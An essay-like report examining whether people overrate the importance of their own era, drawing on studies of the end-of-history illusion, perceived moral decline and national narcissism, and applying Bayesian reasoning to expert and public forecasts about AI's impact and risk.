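Investors had seen several crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous ten years, and none had led to a war between the great powers. If war really was unlikely until the last week of July, the prices were reasonable, but we can't know whether it was. Investors may still look blind, especially as the journalist Henry Noel Brailsford had recently announced that there would be "no more wars among the six great powers". Ferguson thinks the origins of the war became visible only with hindsight.

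Investors tried to apply the lessons of 1914 when another war seemed likely in the late 1930s. They moved their money to safer places in advance, but those lessons turned out to be of limited use in the second war. Ferguson suggests, more tentatively, that a world war stops affecting investors' behaviour after about 25 years, which would mean that the people best prepared to recognise a disaster are those who remember the last one.

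### Sudden events and slow changes

People seem to notice sudden political events more often than economic or intellectual changes, but suddenness alone does not explain the cases very well.

| Turning point | Happened on a known day? | Many people felt the effects within weeks? | Widely recognised within weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the western empire, 476 | Yes | No | No |
| Fall of the Bastille, 1789 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
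| Industrial revolution | No | No | No |
| Darwin and Wallace's papers, 1858 | Yes | No | No |
| First powered flights, 1903 | Yes | No | No |
| Start of the First World War, 1914 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four turning points that people missed have an exact date, so lacking one doesn't explain why most were missed. The third column fits better, since people recognised the events that quickly changed many lives and missed those that did not. This also explains why the bomb belongs with the political events, although it was a product of physics. But eight cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a rule.

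The price studies can't settle the matter, because a search for breaks finds only sudden changes. Willard and colleagues point out that their method would miss a long series of small daily changes even if the total was large. If investors slowly came to expect an industrial revolution, market prices would show no break.

People also notice sudden events that turn out not to matter much, such as Locarno and cold fusion. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but suppose, with invented numbers, that people hail 90% of sudden turning points as historic and 30% of sudden events that later look minor. A sudden turning point would then be three times as likely to be hailed as a minor event, which is a Bayes factor of 3. If people hailed 20% of slow turning points and 2% of slow changes that led nowhere, the factor would be 10. They would miss most slow turning points, but a claim to have spotted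 one would be better evidence than a claim about a sudden event.

### Which kind of change AI might bring

AI has already produced one event that most people missed and another that they noticed quickly. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a paper mainly about machine translation. Like Darwin and Wallace's paper, it went almost unnoticed outside its field. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention quickly, as Darwin's book had, and millions of people tried it within weeks.

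Whether people would notice an economic change depends mostly on its speed. In early industrial Britain, income per person grew by half a percent a year, a rate at which it takes 139 years to double. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, income would double in less than three years, and the change would be obvious to people living through it. If AI added only one percentage point a year, people could much more easily miss the change or credit it to something else, even though its effect over a century would be very large.

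A shift in who holds power could be even harder to notice. Odoacer left the Senate and the consuls in place, and Italians went on living under Roman law. If officials and managers came to accept nearly everything an AI system recommended, there might be no particular day when people stopped making the decisions. But an AI-assisted coup or a deadly accident would be as hard to overlook as the events of August 1914.

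The comparison with Smith and Ricardo fails in one respect, because they did not expect an industrial revolution, while most American voters already tell pollsters that AI has started one. If AI does turn out to be decisive, most people will have been warned. They may still make Sackville's mistake of being right that something enormous has happened but wrong about what comes next.

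## Experiments on how people judge the present against the past and future

Ordinary mistakes in memory and prediction could lead even someone with no wish to be important to overrate the present. Psychologists have studied several of these mistakes, mostly by asking people about their own lives or about how others behave. Some would make the present look special, but one of the best known would probably make people less likely to expect an upheaval.

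### The end-of-history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited most of the 19,000 participants in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) through the website of a French television show. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions for the next decade with 40-year-olds' memories of the same stage of life.

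Both younger and older adults predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. Further studies found the same for preferences and for values, such as the importance of security or success. In the table, β is the standardised gap between predictions and memories. Its square, calculated for this report, is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from whether people were predicting or remembering change.

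| What might change | Participants | β | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | 2% |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | 21% |
| Preferences, such as favourite food or best friend | 7,130 | −0.19 | 4% |

In a smaller study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, while another said they would pay $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years earlier.

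Quoidbach and colleagues write that people seem to regard the present as "a watershed moment" at which they have become who they will always be. Bellemare (2013), in *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, took this as strong evidence for chronocentrism. But the participants were judging themselves rather than history, and they expected less change after the present than before it. People who made the same mistake about the world would be slow to expect another industrial revolution, as Smith and Ricardo were slow to expect the first.

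The illusion could still encourage the First Emperor's kind of chronocentrism, the belief that history has reached its final form. It might also make value lock-in seem more plausible than it is, because someone who can't imagine their own values changing may easily believe that a society's values could stay the same forever.

Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, pointed out that Quoidbach and colleagues had not followed anyone over time, so the older people in their study might have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers had tried to check this with MIDUS, an American survey that measured 3,808 adults' personalities twice, about ten years apart. They used a correlation that would be 1 if nobody changed. It was 0.52 for the MIDUS measurements, 0.51 for their own participants' memories and 0.65 for the predictions, which suggests that participants remembered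 about the right amount of change but predicted too little. However, MIDUS used a different questionnaire, and people's answers vary from one occasion to another even when their personalities don't, so some of the change it recorded was probably noise.

The writer David Berreby reported a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who argued that people can expect some change without predicting any specific one. Suppose you think each of five preferences has a 40% chance of changing in the next ten years. Your best answer for each is "the same", but you expect two of them to change on average, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one changes is 92%. The study's supplement gives this objection some support. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers later reduced to two options. On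 the full scale, which let people express doubt, β was only −0.06.

The personality results have a similar problem, because the researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. If your score is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, the best single forecast is no change, but the actual change will be one point either way. More generally, for any uncertain change X:

|average of X| ≤ average of |X|

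People who forecast the average outcome correctly will tend to predict smaller changes than the ones that happen. Quoidbach and colleagues' best defence against this objection is a follow-up in which they asked 1,163 people either how much they had changed "as a person" or how much they would change. Participants did not have to guess the direction of change, and they still predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

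### Checking predictions against what happened

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, ran the comparison Jarrett had asked for, using a later round of MIDUS. In the survey, 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time, then rated their lives again nine years later. Counting only the size of the change and not its direction, 36% had expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much.

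Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* with an analysis of 3,909 people from the same survey, whose ratings changed by about 0.15 points more than they had predicted. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found almost the same gap in their own sample, but only when they ignored whether ratings rose or fell. When they distinguished rises from falls, they found that people had overestimated their improvement by 0.26 points.

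A gap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 10 is small, and even good forecasters would produce a gap in that direction, so these data give the illusion little support. The evidence about personality is stronger. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compares the public's beliefs with studies that followed people over time. The public underestimated change in the five main personality traits in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on how the researchers counted change. They underestimated change in health in 29% to 43% of comparisons. People may see personality as unusually fixed without expecting everything else to stay the same.

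The illusion may also depend on culture. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, while Chinese participants expected to change about as much. Research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, described in The Psychologist, also found differences between Japanese and American adults. If the illusion is weak or absent in some cultures, it would be a poor explanation for a belief that has appeared in so many.

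### The illusion of moral decline

The Roman historian Livy complained more than 2,000 years ago that his fellow citizens' morals had collapsed. For *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 poll questions that asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morals had declined, and the share who said so hardly changed in 70 years. Most people also reported a decline on 86% of 58 questions asked in 59 other countries.

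In one study, 698 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2000, 2010 and 2020, on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 4.91 for 2000 to 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. The total drop was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

To test whether morals had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered 107 poll questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether they had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Almost 4.5 million Americans answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. The year of the poll explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. People may not describe behaviour accurately, but a steep decline lasting for decades should still have shown up in their answers.

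Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest two causes that could work together. The first is biased exposure: people hear more about strangers behaving badly than behaving well, partly because of the news. The second is biased memory: bad events tend to fade faster than good ones. An invented example shows how these could make people see a decline that never happened. Suppose each good act you hear about adds one point to your impression of people that year, and each bad act subtracts one. Twenty years later, you have kept half of the good points but only 30% of the bad ones. If you heard about more bad acts than good, that year now seems better than it did at the time.

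| | Acts heard about each year | Impression at the time | Impression 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 40 good, 60 bad | −20 | +2 |
| Friends and family | 70 good, 30 bad | +40 | +26 |

If everyone behaves the same in both years, strangers will seem to have worsened from +2 to −20, and friends will seem to have improved from +26 to +40. Mastroianni and Gilbert found this pattern among 283 Americans, who thought that people in general had become worse since 2005 but that the people they had known the whole time had become better by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale.

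The theory also predicts that people will see no decline in the years before they were born, since they have no memories of them. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 387 people about those years and later ones. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before, and 5.13 for the year of birth. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021. Both results fit the theory, but people might also rate their friends highly just because they like them. The researchers accept that they have not shown that these two biases cause the illusion.

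People can believe that morals are getting worse without believing that the present is decisive. Participants reported more decline over longer periods, as if it were gradual, and a gradual decline need not have a turning point. The result about birth years is more relevant. If people date the start of the decline to roughly when they were born, a 30-year-old in 2021 would put it in about 1991 and a 70-year-old in about 1951. They can't both be right, and each would be placing the start of a historical change within their own lifetime.

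People also seem to exaggerate how much public opinion has changed. Mastroianni describes asking 943 Americans to estimate old and recent poll results on subjects such as gun control and immigration (*You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Experimental History). Respondents overestimated the change on 57% of the 51 questions. This error makes the recent past look like a time of upheaval, so it comes closer to supporting chronocentrism than the end-of-history illusion does.

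*The accuracy of gist* re-examines these estimates, along with data from two other studies, to test whether people get the general picture right even when their percentages are wrong. Someone who thinks support for a policy rose from 20% to 70%, when it rose from 35% to 65%, is right that support grew but overstates the increase by two-thirds.

### Kids these days

In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) trace complaints about the young back to at least 624 BC. In their first study, 1,824 American adults said on average that children respected their elders less than children did when the adults were young. People with authoritarian views were especially likely to think so (β of about 0.27). Another 1,500 adults thought that children enjoyed reading less than children used to, and this belief was stronger among people who recognised more authors' names (β of 0.23).

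The belief did not extend to children's intelligence. Protzko and Schooler asked 134 people about it, and on average they said it had not changed, although test scores have risen in the United States. Only people with larger vocabularies tended to see a decline (0.17).

Protzko and Schooler think that people who are good at something notice when others are not, and also remember the children of the past as being like their own present selves. To test the part about memory, they gave 1,500 people false scores that placed them in either the top or the bottom 15% for being well read. People who received low scores remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this made them slightly less critical of children today. The effect was tiny (β = 0.009) and only just statistically significant. The false scores had barely changed how well read people thought they were, so a stronger test might find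 a larger effect. This experiment can't show that memory explains much of people's criticism of children today.

The follow-up, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, provides better support for the memory theory. People with more of a bad trait, such as narcissism, were less likely to think that children had become worse in that respect. The theory predicts this because narcissists should remember the children of the past as narcissistic too.

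As in the moral studies, people in these studies mostly thought that things are getting worse. But participants in the fourth study thought that today's adults enjoy reading as much as adults used to, so in their view the decline began with today's children. Someone who believes that might expect trouble when those children grow up, which is a much smaller claim than that the next few decades will decide humanity's future.

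### Overrating whatever one is thinking about

A focusing illusion occurs when people give too much weight to what they are paying attention to. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, tested this on 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, and others guessed the rating of a similar student at another university.

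After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, students' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points between the two regions. But Midwestern students guessed that Californians would be 0.57 points more satisfied, and Californians guessed 0.64 points. Both gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations. Students thought about the weather when they compared the regions, but people usually don't think about the weather they live with. Telling half of the students that the survey was about climate made no difference, so a slight hint was not enough to produce the illusion.

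Schkade and Kahneman originally wanted to know how well people could predict the effect of climate change on future generations. People who think hard about one change may forget how much will stay the same, and this mistake could also affect predictions about a war or a new technology. According to the review in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, people overestimate how much election results will affect their feelings, which may be one reason why so many elections seem to be the most important ever.

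Schkade and Kahneman also describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and Shane Frederick. Some people predicted how much various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and others judged how much similar changes had affected theirs over the last decade. The predicted effects were much larger. This looks like the opposite of the end-of-history illusion. The difference may be that Loewenstein and Frederick named particular changes, while Quoidbach and colleagues left people to imagine them. If so, people may underestimate future change in general but overestimate the effect of any change a questioner mentions. Gallup's 2025 poll mentioned AI by name, so it may have encouraged people to overrate AI's future impact.

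These results apply to history only up to a point, because satisfaction is not the same as importance. The industrial revolution would still have been a turning point even if it had made nobody happier.

Murphy, Stefanidi and Brewer (2025), in *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance*, had 103 students study 20 scientific theories and then try to name each one from its definition. The students also rated how important each theory was for understanding the world, from 0 to 100. They gave an average of 67 to theories they could name and 61 to those they could not. The gap was about 5 points after the researchers adjusted for how familiar the theories already were, and about 2.5 points in a second experiment with 205 students.

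The students may have remembered some theories because they found them important, rather than the other way round. If memory does affect judgements of importance, it should favour events that people lived through, which might help explain why they name so many recent events from world history. But a bias of a few points in 100 would not by itself make an ordinary decade look like the most important ever.

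Another possible bias depends on age. Smithsonian magazine's *Everything Important Happened to You Between 11 And 30* describes a study in which 200 Americans imagined a typical baby and predicted when the most important public event of its life would happen. They tended to choose its youth, although wars and disasters can happen at any age. Janssen, in *Also no support for the youth bias*, argues that participants may instead have been using their own memories of public events. Koppel (2020), in *The Cultural, Conceptual, and Methodological Robustness of the Youth Bias*, reports that the bias held up in a series of further studies. If the bias is real, it would lead a 20-year-old to overrate the present and a 70-year-old to overrate events of fifty years ago.

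### How to test the belief itself

No published experiment seems to have directly measured whether people overrate the present's importance in history. Polls can't show this either, because the present may really be unusual.

Researchers could get round this by inventing a country with a history of ten centuries. Every participant would read the same account of the first six. One group would imagine living in the sixth century, and the other in the tenth, after the records of the seventh to the tenth had burned. Both groups would know the same facts and differ only in whether the sixth century was "now". They would then estimate the chance that the sixth century was the most important so far, and the chance that it was the most important of all ten. If the first group gave higher answers, the only explanation would be that they thought of the sixth century as their own time. To have an 80%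 chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group.

The researchers could also write several versions, making the sixth century decisive in some and ordinary in others. Comparing how often people called it decisive in the two kinds of version would give a Bayes factor for the feeling of living at a turning point. However, the bias might be weaker than in real life, because participants don't have children or read the news in an imaginary country.

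A yearly poll could test the same thing in the real world if it ran for several decades. Respondents would estimate how many of the ten nearest years, five before and five after, will turn out to be less important than the current one. Only one year in any pair can be more important than the other, so the correct answers must average about five over a long period, even if history is speeding up. If people's answers averaged seven, they would be overrating the present.

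## Whether the wish to matter inflates the belief, including beliefs about AI

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the American essayist Freddie deBoer attributes the belief more to vanity than to mistakes of memory or attention. He thinks Yuval Noah Harari, Francis Fukuyama, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and "every tech company CEO", among others, exaggerate the importance of their own time. He wants them to ask how much of their view comes from a "deep-seated need to believe that their times are important", which they might feel because they think they are important or want to be.

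The accusation is most serious for people who build AI. They would be among the most influential people who have ever lived if AI determines the future, but only successful software developers if it turns out to be an ordinary technology. They could be biased without lying, just by looking a little harder for mistakes in the arguments against AI's importance than in the arguments for it.

deBoer gives no evidence that the people on his list have this need, apart from the fact that they hold the belief. One of his readers replied that he might have an "internal urge" of his own, to believe that the present is nothing special.

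MacAskill's milder suspicion is that people who want more done about extinction, including himself and Parfit, may overstate the danger. He adds that people tend to collect arguments for conclusions they have already reached. But he is describing a wish for action, which a modest person could also have.

### Overrating one's own country

No one seems to have tested whether self-importance makes people overrate their own era, but psychologists have run similar tests with places. For *We Made History* (2018), Franklin Zaromb and colleagues asked 6,185 students in 35 countries what percentage their own country had contributed to world history. The average answer was 11% in Switzerland, 30% in the United States and 61% in Russia. The averages for all 35 countries add up to 1,156%, and those for Russia, Britain and India alone come to 169%.

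Zaromb and colleagues see this as evidence of "national narcissism", which would support deBoer. They also measured the students' national pride and loyalty, but Singal (2018) points out in *“National narcissism” is rife, finds survey of 35 countries* that the correlation between pride and the size of the estimates was only 0.2, so pride accounts for about 4% of the variation. If the students were mainly flattering themselves, the proudest should have given much higher estimates than the rest.

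The question was also vague. *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, a critical blog post, notes that students could not answer "don't know" and may not have realised that the shares of all countries had to add up to 100%. A student who answered 50% may have meant only "quite a lot". Each country's students also came from a single university.

Americans overrate their home states in much the same way. According to *Collective Narcissism*, 2,898 Americans estimated their state's contribution to US history, and the averages ranged from 9% in Iowa to 41% in Virginia. The averages for all 50 states added up to 907%. People from elsewhere gave these states much lower figures, but even those were too high, though outsiders had no local pride to satisfy. Residents also know more about their own state. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a study in which people overstated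 their home state's influence more if they could recall more about it than about two other states.

Morgan Quinn Ross and colleagues removed the influence of pride by inventing a country called Oloram. *Why do we overestimate the importance of the country we live in?* (Warren, 2020) describes how they asked 302 people what share of Oloram's history came from one of its territories, Adivigan. Participants had no reason to think Adivigan was special, so the sensible answer was an equal share.

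| Territories in Oloram | Equal share | Average estimate for Adivigan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 12% |

The average American state got 18% from its own residents (907 divided by 50), 16 percentage points more than an equal share. Adivigan, as one of 50 territories, got 10 points more than an equal share from people with no connection to it. If two such different experiments can be compared, roughly 60% of the Americans' exaggeration would have happened without pride. Knowing more about their own state could account for much of the rest. In a later experiment with 20 territories, people who read detailed facts about Adivigan gave it 36%, while people who had read almost nothing about it gave it 14%.

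The same could happen with time. People know far more about the present than about the ninth century, and they may lump most other centuries together as "the past", which would lead them to overrate the present without being vain. Ross and colleagues also found a way to correct the mistake. Participants gave Adivigan 39% when they rated it alone, but when they had to rate all five territories of Oloram, they gave each one 20% on average. Pollsters could likewise ask people to divide 100 points among the last twenty centuries. People would then at least have to think about the other centuries, although an equal division would be wrong because some centuries did matter more.

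### The need to feel significant

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that the wish to matter is a basic human motive, and that people who feel humiliated or insignificant are drawn to causes that promise to make them important again. He developed this theory mainly to explain why people join violent groups. Login George and Crystal Park, who study meaning in life, treat mattering as one of its three parts. In their questionnaire, they ask people whether it would still matter in a thousand years that they had existed.

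This research makes the motive deBoer describes plausible, but it concerns how people feel about their own lives and what they join, not how they judge periods of history. People can also satisfy the need to matter by having children, practising a religion or being good at a job. Living in an important time is not a very effective way to satisfy it, because most people play no part in the important events, as was true of almost everyone alive during the French Revolution. They also share the distinction with everyone else alive, which is more than eight billion people if AI makes this the decisive century.

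The wish to matter should therefore have most effect on people who expect to play a part in events. This explanation fits Li Si, who won promotion with his speech, better than it fits the Millerites, who had no part to play but may have enjoyed knowing about the end first. Billet and colleagues' questionnaire asked people how much they could personally influence the end of the world. A researcher could give the same people both this questionnaire and a measure of the need for significance, then test whether the scores correlate.

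### Whether AI insiders give higher estimates

If the wish to matter drives beliefs about AI, people whose work would matter more if the stakes were high should rate AI's importance higher than equally well-informed outsiders do. Estimates of extinction risk are a poor test of this motive, because someone who builds AI would presumably rather go down in history for curing diseases than for killing everyone.

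A better test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys by the US-based Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the participants as experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. The experts include computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists. In spring 2026 all three groups estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

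The results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The average levels cover only people who answered in both years.

| Group | Chance of level 8 | Chance of level 9 | Chance of level 10 | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |
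| Public | – | – | – | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. Superforecasters can be good at their work whether or not AI matters, so they have less reason than the experts to want it to matter. Yet their estimates were close to the experts', and over nine months they had raised them almost twice as much as the experts had. deBoer would have trouble explaining this as vanity.

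The experts also mostly agreed with one another. In the panel's first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The economists' forecasts were much like those of people in the AI industry, though an economist can have a distinguished career even if AI disappoints.

This is good evidence against a large bias among AI experts in general. It is weaker evidence about the people at the top of the leading AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry participants worked for one of the five companies that the panel's organisers counted as leading. The heads of those companies do expect more from AI than the panel did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster.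 The median expert on the panel then expected something more like electricity or the car. This is the pattern deBoer would expect, but it could also arise because company heads have seen models that outsiders have not, and because they have products to sell.

If self-importance inflates beliefs about AI, AI researchers should think conscious AI likelier than other people do, because creating conscious beings would be a far more momentous achievement than creating useful software. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. Overall, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly.

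### Estimates of danger

Estimates of how dangerous AI is differ much more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the expert panel's estimates for an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Hubinger therefore gave at least five times the panel's 2050 probability to a worse event with an earlier deadline.

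Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI sound scientific but have no data behind them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that making up a number is easier than keeping track of everything that might affect the answer. They are right that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction as an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Without such a calculation, a person's wishes can more easily affect the number. But someone who puts the risk at almost zero has no better data, and their wishes may affect their estimate too.

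People with similar stakes disagree too much for vanity to be the main explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from well-known people in AI, which range from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the same line of research, and all three will be more famous if AI changes the world. Yet Hinton gave 10 to 20%, Bengio 20% and LeCun less than 0.01%.

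Outsiders are sometimes more worried about AI than experts are. In a later round of the panel, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The public can sound more alarmed than the experts about extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, few of whom can have had careers that depended on AI. In that survey, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

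The public's estimates of existential risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one comparison, the median estimate was 5% under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another, which gave different examples and asked for odds instead of a percentage. A gap between two groups' estimates therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question.

### Experts who were too cautious

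In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The experts in the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

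Nobody can yet check these forecasts for 2100, but participants in the 2022 tournament also made short-term ones. On questions about AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

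The experts expected more progress from AI than the superforecasters did, as deBoer would predict, but still less than occurred. If a wish to matter raised their forecasts, the forecasts were still too low. This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since a person can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. But sceptics can't point to a record of exaggeration by these experts. The forecasts of company leaders who predicted faster progress would have to be scored separately.

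### Selection, knowledge and money

People choose their work partly because of what they already believe, and this can produce a large gap between the beliefs of insiders and outsiders even if nobody is vain or changes their mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30 of the more worried students and 9 of the others go into AI safety, the average estimate will be about 16% in that field and about 2% among everyone else.

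Selection probably explains many of the highest survey figures, because people who think the risk from AI is negligible rarely build careers around it or attend events about it. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject were asked almost the same question before it began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause.

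Insiders also know things that outsiders do not, so a higher estimate from an AI company may reflect better information. To separate these causes, researchers could follow applicants for jobs at AI companies and compare those who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since both groups would have started with similar beliefs. If estimates then rose only among those hired, selection could not be the reason, but it would still be hard to tell whether they had learned something at work or had come to enjoy feeling important.

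People in AI have a financial motive to exaggerate how powerful their products are, but the same motive should make them reluctant to ask for limits on their own work. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

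Simple greed does not explain such views very well, although signing a letter takes little effort, and rules that applied to everyone might protect the companies already in the lead. The wish to matter is harder to rule out, because a person who asks the whole world to slow down their field must think the field is very important.

### Reasons to want an ordinary present

Many people would prefer the present to be ordinary. They have mortgages, pensions and children at school, and they planned their lives assuming the world would stay roughly the same. In a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 458*, Clark said that much of the world seemed to be "in denial" about what AI systems could already do. He called this a "retreat from the present" and challenged his listeners to explain how the world could stay normal. Clark's company benefits when people take AI seriously,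 so he has a motive for diagnosing denial in those who don't. The YouGov figures fit his description, since more than half of Americans say that AI may well destroy humanity and most carry on as before, though they may not mean it very seriously.

Fear of looking foolish is another motive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was sceptical for many years of the idea that this could be the most important century in human history, but later argued for it. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), he writes that the idea's "wildness" was probably the biggest reason for his scepticism. He expects readers to think it far more likely that he has "delusions of grandeur" than that they live at such a time.

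Karnofsky's account is one man's memory of his own reasons, but many academics and journalists must share the motive he describes. If you announce a turning point and nothing happens, people may remember it for the rest of your career, as they remember Fukuyama. Few people lose their reputations by calling a real turning point overrated, partly because so many others do the same. Even Rutherford, who had as much to gain as anyone from an atomic age, called atomic power "moonshine".

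The fear of sounding foolish could push people towards opposite conclusions, depending on where they work. Predicting that AI will transform the world within ten years may be embarrassing at a university dinner, as may denying it at an AI company. No one has measured this fear and the wish to matter well enough to say which is stronger, so it would be wrong to lower every estimate just because some people like to feel important.

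### What a debunking argument can do

If a debunking argument showed that someone believes in AI's importance largely because they want to matter, their testimony would be weaker evidence. Bayes factors can measure how much weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness with no such motive would call the present decisive with probability 0.9 if it was and 0.1 if it was not, so their testimony has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. A witness who wants to matter would also call it decisive with probability 0.9 if it was, but with probability 0.6 if it was not, so their testimony has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

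We can now add a piece of evidence that anyone can check without relying on the witness, with a Bayes factor of 10. The table starts from a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

| Witness | Bayes factor of testimony | Probability after testimony | Probability after the independent evidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 9 | 32% | 83% |
| Wants to matter | 1.5 | 7% | 44% |
| Nobody testifies | 1 | 5% | 34% |

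The witness's motive matters a lot if the witness's word is all you have. But the independent evidence multiplies the odds by 10 in every row, whatever the witness wants. Learning that a witness's word is not evidence either way should return you to your prior, not push you below it. The motive would count against the belief only if the witness were more likely to assert it when it was false than when it was true.

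The rule also applies to people who say the present is ordinary. If deBoer would write his essay whether or not AI was about to change everything, the fact that he wrote it is weak evidence that AI is not about to do so. But his arithmetic about the length of human history does not depend on his motives, and readers can check it.

A thousand witnesses who share a motive and have read the same arguments may provide little more evidence than one. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Suppose an AI company employee would resign in protest with probability 0.05 if the danger were real and 0.002 if it were not. A resignation would then favor the danger being real by a Bayes factor of 25, even though most employees would stay either way.

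Motives can also affect which evidence people see. In his Oxford lecture, Clark relied on a graph of AI systems' scores on more than 40 tests. Outsiders can check the scores, but someone who wants AI to look important might choose tests on which it is improving quickly, and a sceptic could choose tests on which it does badly. The best protection is to agree on the tests before the results come in, as the 2022 forecasters did with the Mathematical Olympiad, which has its own questions and standard for a gold medal.

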